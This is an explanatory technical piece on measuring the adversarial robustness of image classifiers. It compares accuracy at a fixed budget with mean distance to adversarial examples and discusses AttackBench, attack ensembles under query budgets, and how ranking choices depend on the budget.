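A team that computes both adversarial accuracy and empirical robustness may find that each measure favours a different model. Suppose that models P and Q both classify the same four test inputs correctly, with these distances to the nearest adversarial example:

| | d(x) for the four inputs | Adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.03 | Adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.06 | Mean distance |
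|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Model Q | 0.01, 0.01, 0.10, 0.20 | 50% | 50% | 0.08 |

At a budget of 0.03, P has the higher adversarial accuracy, but Q has the higher mean distance. At 0.06, Q is higher on both. These figures are exact, so a better attack would not remove the disagreement.

### Height and area

A robustness curve plots adversarial accuracy against ε. It starts at the clean accuracy when ε = 0 and drops by 1/n each time ε reaches the distance of another of the n test inputs. P's curve stays at 100% until 0.05 and then drops to 0. Q's curve falls to 50% at 0.01, to 25% at 0.10 and to 0 at 0.20.

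The area under this curve is the mean distance. Each input adds 1/n to the height of the curve for every budget from 0 up to d(x), and nothing beyond that. It therefore contributes a strip of height 1/n and length d(x), and the strips add up to

area = ∫ adversarial accuracy(ε) dε = (1/n) × the sum of d(x) = mean of d(x)

An input that the model already gets wrong has a distance of 0 and adds no area. For Q, the area is 1 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.08.

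Adversarial accuracy is thus the height of the curve at one budget, and the mean distance is the area under the whole curve. If one model's curve is never below another's, that model scores at least as high on both measures, so the measures can rank two models differently only if their curves cross.

The same graph shows both kinds of attack error. A curve drawn from an attack's distances is never below the true curve. The vertical gap at a given ε is the share of inputs for which the attack misses an adversarial example, and the area between the curves is the average overshoot. In the five-input example, attack B's one overshoot makes its curve 20 percentage points too high between budgets of 0.05 and 0.07, but adds only 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 to the area.

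One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget. A fixed-budget attack gives only one point per run, as *Adversarial Pruning* notes. An evaluator can shorten the later runs by starting with the smallest budget and attacking only the inputs that no earlier run has broken, since an adversarial example within a small budget is also within a larger one.

### Crossings in real networks

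Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared small CIFAR-10 networks, each with two convolutional layers. The adversarial accuracies in the table are converted from the networks' error rates under ℓ∞ attacks. Margin regularisation is a penalty that pushes the decision boundary away from the training inputs.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
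|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four hardened networks, the one with plain adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. Researchers commonly use budgets in this range for CIFAR-10. The accuracies come from PGD with a library's standard settings, so they are upper bounds, and a stronger attack could easily reverse the one-point difference at the bottom of the last column. The weakness of the attack is less likely to explain why the plainly trained network's five-point lead over the network trained on a provable bound becomes a 19-point deficit.

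In theory, two curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, Risse and colleagues construct a dataset and two perfectly accurate classifiers such that the first does better at every budget on one list and the second does better at every budget on the other. The dataset needs only one feature, with label-0 inputs far to the left and label-1 inputs far to the right. One classifier's threshold is near the left group and the other's is near the right group. Each classifier's curve depends only on the group near its threshold, because the other group is too far away to matter. The positions of the inputs in each group therefore determine one curve without affecting the other.

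Changing the norm can also reverse a ranking. For a linear classifier with weights w, switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ multiplies every distance by the ℓ2 length of w divided by its ℓ1 length. This factor is at most 1, so the curve keeps its shape and either narrows or stays the same. The factor is 5/7 for w = (3, 4) and 1 for w = (5, 0). If the first of these classifiers has a mean ℓ2 distance of 0.6 and the second 0.5, their mean ℓ∞ distances are 0.43 and 0.5, so the second ranks higher under ℓ∞.

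Risse and colleagues also found that, of 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget and five examined a wide range. A designer who always tests at one budget may end up fitting the model to it. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, the curves of networks trained at ε = 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1, possibly because training had moved the decision boundary only just past the budget.

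### AttackBench

Some crossings may occur because the attack misses more adversarial examples on one model than on another. Before comparing models, an evaluator therefore needs to know how close each estimated curve is to the best one available. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that measures this, and covers 20 gradient attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' designers.

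The benchmark software wraps each model in a counter that records queries, meaning forward and backward passes through the network. Each attack may use up to 2,000 queries per input. The software keeps the smallest adversarial perturbation the attack finds, even if the attack itself would have returned a later, larger one.

For each input, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any of the attacks found. These distances give the best known curve for the model. They then rate each attack by how close its own curve comes to this one:

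optimality = (c × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) ÷ (c × ε₀ − area under the best known curve)

Here c is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. Both areas are measured only up to ε₀. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best known distance on every input, and 0 if it finds no adversarial example closer than ε₀. Its overall score is the average of its scores on several models.

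In the five-input example, ε₀ is 0.20, the largest of the true distances, and the area under the best curve is their mean, 0.08. Attack B has an area of 0.084, so its score is (0.20 − 0.084) ÷ (0.20 − 0.08), or 97%. Attack A finds three adversarial examples at 0.06 and none for the other two inputs, which count as 0.20. Its area is 0.116 and its score is 70%. Yet attack A gave the correct adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.06, while attack B's estimate was 20 points too high. A good score for the whole curve therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate at a particular budget.

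The score also depends on the hardest input to attack, because that input sets ε₀. If the fifth distance were 2.0 instead of 0.20, attack B would score 99.7% with the same error on the third input. An attack can therefore score close to 100% and still make errors that matter near a small budget.

Few attacks came close to the best known curve. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary of the results, lists σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the most consistent. The choice of software mattered as much as the attack. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. A team using the second version could have mistaken a software fault for robustness.

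Cinà and colleagues warn that areas from different models are not directly comparable, because the models have different clean accuracies. This is a problem when rating attacks, since inputs that the model already misclassifies should not count in an attack's favor. When rating models, the comparison should include the difference in clean accuracy, so misclassified inputs should count as 0.

### Combining attacks under a query budget

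AttackBench rates attacks one at a time, but the best known curve comes from combining them all. Running every attack in full on each new model would take too long. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed a way to choose a smaller combination of attacks that comes close to this curve, which they call the attack frontier.

Scionis and colleagues' pool contains seven minimum-norm methods, including DDN, Fast Minimum-Norm and a new version of APGD that adjusts its budget during the run. Most can also start from five random points, and all can aim at each of the nine most likely wrong labels. Each run can use up to 1,000 queries per image. They recorded the best distance after every ten queries, so they could work out afterwards what any shorter run would have found.

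They then divided a total query budget among the attacks:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. Consider every way of giving one attack a larger allowance, in multiples of 100 queries.
3. Choose the increase that raises the average optimality most per added query.
4. Repeat until the total budget runs out or no increase helps.

This produces three ensembles with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each extending the one before. Some attacks receive only 100 or 200 queries because longer runs rarely improve on what they find early. The procedure is greedy, so it may miss a better way to divide the queries among the attacks.

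Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. They used 1,000 images per network. Each AutoAttack run uses a fixed budget, so they ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines to get a curve. The table compares AutoAttack with the largest ensemble on the 13 held-out networks. The last two columns use the standard budget for each norm and dataset, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞.

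| Norm | Mean optimality, AutoAttack | Mean optimality, ensemble | Curves on which the ensemble is at least as good | Networks on which it is at least as good at the standard budget | Mean difference in measured accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | ensemble 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | ensemble 1.5 points lower |
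| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | ensemble 0.2 points higher |

A lower measured accuracy means a stronger attack, so the ensemble is clearly better under ℓ2, even at a single budget. Under ℓ∞, the ensemble does better on most whole curves, but AutoAttack is slightly stronger at the standard budget. Part of the ensemble's advantage on whole curves may come from the straight lines drawn between AutoAttack's points. Wherever the curve bends upwards, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

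AutoAttack is also faster if the evaluator needs only one ℓ∞ score. At the standard budget, it used 192 to 6,691 queries per image on the held-out networks, and used the most on those that were hardest to break. AutoAttack needs several such runs to produce a ten-point curve, whereas the ensemble produces the full curve with at most 12,000 queries.

#### Best known is not closest possible

An optimality of 100% means only that no attack in the pool did better. If every attack misses the same adversarial examples, the best known curve is too high, and all of the attacks can still score well. Gradient masking could have this effect because every attack in the pool follows gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't faithfully evaluate models that mask gradients, and suggest adding attacks that don't need gradients.

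Even on networks without obvious masking, an attack with a high optimality score can still miss adversarial examples. The largest ensemble had an ℓ∞ optimality of 99.4% on one ImageNet network. At the standard budget, the network's accuracy was 33.1% against the ensemble and 32.2% against AutoAttack, so AutoAttack succeeded on at least nine of the 1,000 images after the ensemble had failed on them.

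This also limits a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues recommend for comparing a new model with an established one. They reject the new model without further testing if its curve under the 4,000-query ensemble is already below the established model's curve under the 12,000-query ensemble. More queries can only lower the new model's curve, so it would also score lower under the full ensemble. But the established model's curve is an upper bound too, and a better attack might lower it further. Proving that the new model is less robust would require a lower bound for the established model.

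### How far do models move?

Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten different ℓ2 budgets. As the budget varied, 17 of the networks moved by at least five places. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten networks moved by at least two places. Some of this movement probably has little practical meaning, because the order mostly follows clean accuracy at very small budgets and can depend on a few images at very large ones.

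The Defense Optimality Index ranks models without requiring a choice of budget. For each image, it takes the largest distance that any of the models achieves. A model's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under the curve of these largest distances. For P and Q, the largest distances are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.10, so P scores 50% and Q scores 80%.

By the area identity, this index is the model's mean distance divided by a number that is the same for every model, so it ranks models exactly as mean distance does. Adding a very robust model to the pool can lower all the other scores, but it can't change their order.

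The published tables thus allow a direct comparison of the two measures on real networks. This table shows four of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ2, all tested with the 12,000-query ensemble.

| Norm used in adversarial training | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Place | Defense Optimality Index | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 77.1% | 1st | 82.0% | 1st |
| ℓ∞ | 70.3% | 5th | 59.5% | 8th |
| ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14th | 73.9% | 3rd |
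| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 58.9% | 15th | 60.4% | 7th |

The network trained under ℓ1 resists attacks on fewer images at ε = 0.5 than the one trained under ℓ∞, but its mean distance is 24% larger because the nearest errors tend to be much further away on the images where it resists attacks. The eight-point gap in accuracy is too large to be explained by a few unusual images. Q and P show the same pattern.

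Under ℓ∞, by contrast, the two measures rank the 20 networks in nearly the same order. No network's rank differs by more than two places between accuracy at 8/255 and the index. A RobustBench ranking may therefore be a fairly good guide to mean distance under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2.

A published disagreement between accuracy and distance may come from how the distance was measured rather than from crossing curves. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) report that a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than one with ordinary adversarial training (35.5% against 34.5%) but a smaller boundary distance (9.0 against 9.3). However, they measured distance along random directions, which usually miss the nearest error, so their distance is not an estimate of d(x).

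### One budget or the whole curve?

A single budget is the better choice when the attacker has a known limit. If an attacker can change at most three fields of a form, for example, accuracy at an ℓ0 budget of 3 is the relevant measure. A shared budget also lets researchers compare results from different papers, and it lets evaluators use all their computing time to check, for each input, whether any change within the budget causes an error. Verifiers can often determine this when finding the exact distance would take too long.

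The usual budgets for images have a weaker justification. Risse and colleagues found no stated reasons for them in the literature. To see what budgets would make sense, they measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest pair of images with different labels. It was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. They conclude that a classifier must trade accuracy against robustness once the budget reaches about this distance.

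A budget of half the distance is enough to cause a conflict, because the image midway between the two is then within the budget of both, and the classifier can give it only one label. For the traffic signs, half the distance is 0.035, or about 9/255, so the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is close to the limit. At the limit itself, the conflict affects only one pair of images. For MNIST, half the distance is 0.44, well above the usual budget of 0.3.

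The whole curve is more useful when the attacker's limit is unknown. It shows where the ranking of two models reverses and whether a model stops being robust just past the perturbation budget used in its training. If accuracy stays high at budgets that should defeat any classifier, the curve can also reveal that the attack is failing.

Reducing the curve to its area loses much of this information. Scionis and colleagues point out that the area doesn't show whether a model is robust to small changes or to large ones. It also counts distances that no attacker may need to cover. Q's higher mean depends on its last two inputs, at 0.10 and 0.20. If we cap distances at 0.06, Q's four distances become 0.01, 0.01, 0.06 and 0.06, and their mean is 0.035, while P's mean is still 0.05. Q's mean is higher than P's only if the cap is above 0.09.

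The area under the accuracy curve up to a limit, divided by that limit, is the average accuracy against an attacker whose budget is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and the limit. Choosing the limit therefore means assuming a range of attack budgets. With a limit of 0.06, the average is 83% for P and 58% for Q, but with a limit of 0.20, it is 25% for P and 40% for Q. An evaluator who considers some budgets more likely can give those parts of the curve more weight.
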